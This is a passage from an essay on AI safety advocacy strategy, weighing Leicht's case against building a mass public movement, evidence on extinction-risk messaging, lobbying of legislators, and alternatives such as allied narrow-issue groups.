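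Leicht thinks a popular movement would do more harm than good. He argues that few people would protest over extinction alone, so to grow, the movement would have to recruit people worried about jobs, the environment or rich technology companies, who would reasonably expect it to work on their problems. Useful safety policy also keeps changing. A campaign for a pause at the level of GPT-4, the leading model of 2023, would make little sense today, but supporters who had marched for it might see a new demand as a betrayal.

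He adds that nobody can see the risk of extinction go down. Road safety campaigners could move from seat belts to speed limits because they could count deaths and see what worked. An AI safety movement has no such count, so it would probably drift towards causes with clearer victories. It could then drop extinction risk, even though people concerned about that risk had paid to build the movement. In the April article he also worried that people with little background knowledge would struggle to contribute usefully, though he admitted he had no solution to the gap between insiders and everyone else.

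*Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, an EA Forum post, cites experiments by Hoes and Gilardi with 10,800 people in America and Britain. Reading about existential risk made participants more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms. This is good evidence against the common complaint from AI ethics that talk of extinction distracts the public from those harms. It doesn't address Leicht's opposite fear, that immediate harms will draw attention away from extinction. His fear also concerns what organisations and legislators do over several years, which an experiment on readers can't test.

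The same post suggests that the best message depends on the audience. It reports that a three-person team at the campaign group ControlAI persuaded more than a hundred parliamentarians to back AI safety measures by warning of extinction. Legislators can spend an hour on an unfamiliar argument, while a passer-by handed a leaflet gives it a few seconds. A community that has mostly tried to convince experts and officials could therefore keep succeeding with them and still have almost no public following.

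Leicht also fears that the public would judge careful policy researchers by the movement's most extreme members. The Center for AI Safety faced this problem on a small scale when it hired Sherman to lead its public engagement. It parted with him a little over two weeks later, after podcast clips appeared in which he said the proper reaction to the AI race would be to burn down the labs. He said he regretted the wording. A movement of a hundred thousand people would produce many more such clips, and opponents would gladly attribute the views in them to everyone who works on AI safety.

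McCoy and Leicht disagree mainly about whether early laws on popular issues would make it easier to pass later laws on extinction risk. A law on chatbots for children could help if it creates a regulator with technical staff, because legislators can give that regulator further duties later. But if the law satisfies voters who wanted "something done about AI", the next bill may never get a hearing. Researchers could test this by following similar American states over several years, some with broad coalitions and some with only expert lobbying, and comparing what their laws require for the most advanced models.

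Leicht proposes supporting separate groups with narrow aims, such as Encode, a youth organisation that has campaigned for laws against AI-made images of child abuse. Artists could organise around copyright, and unions around jobs. The AI safety movement would gain allies without asking them to adopt its views, but this would do little to change who works in the field. A mother in Ohio who joins a campaign about chatbots may help to pass a law, but she wouldn't meet anyone from METR, tell them her concerns or hear about a fellowship.
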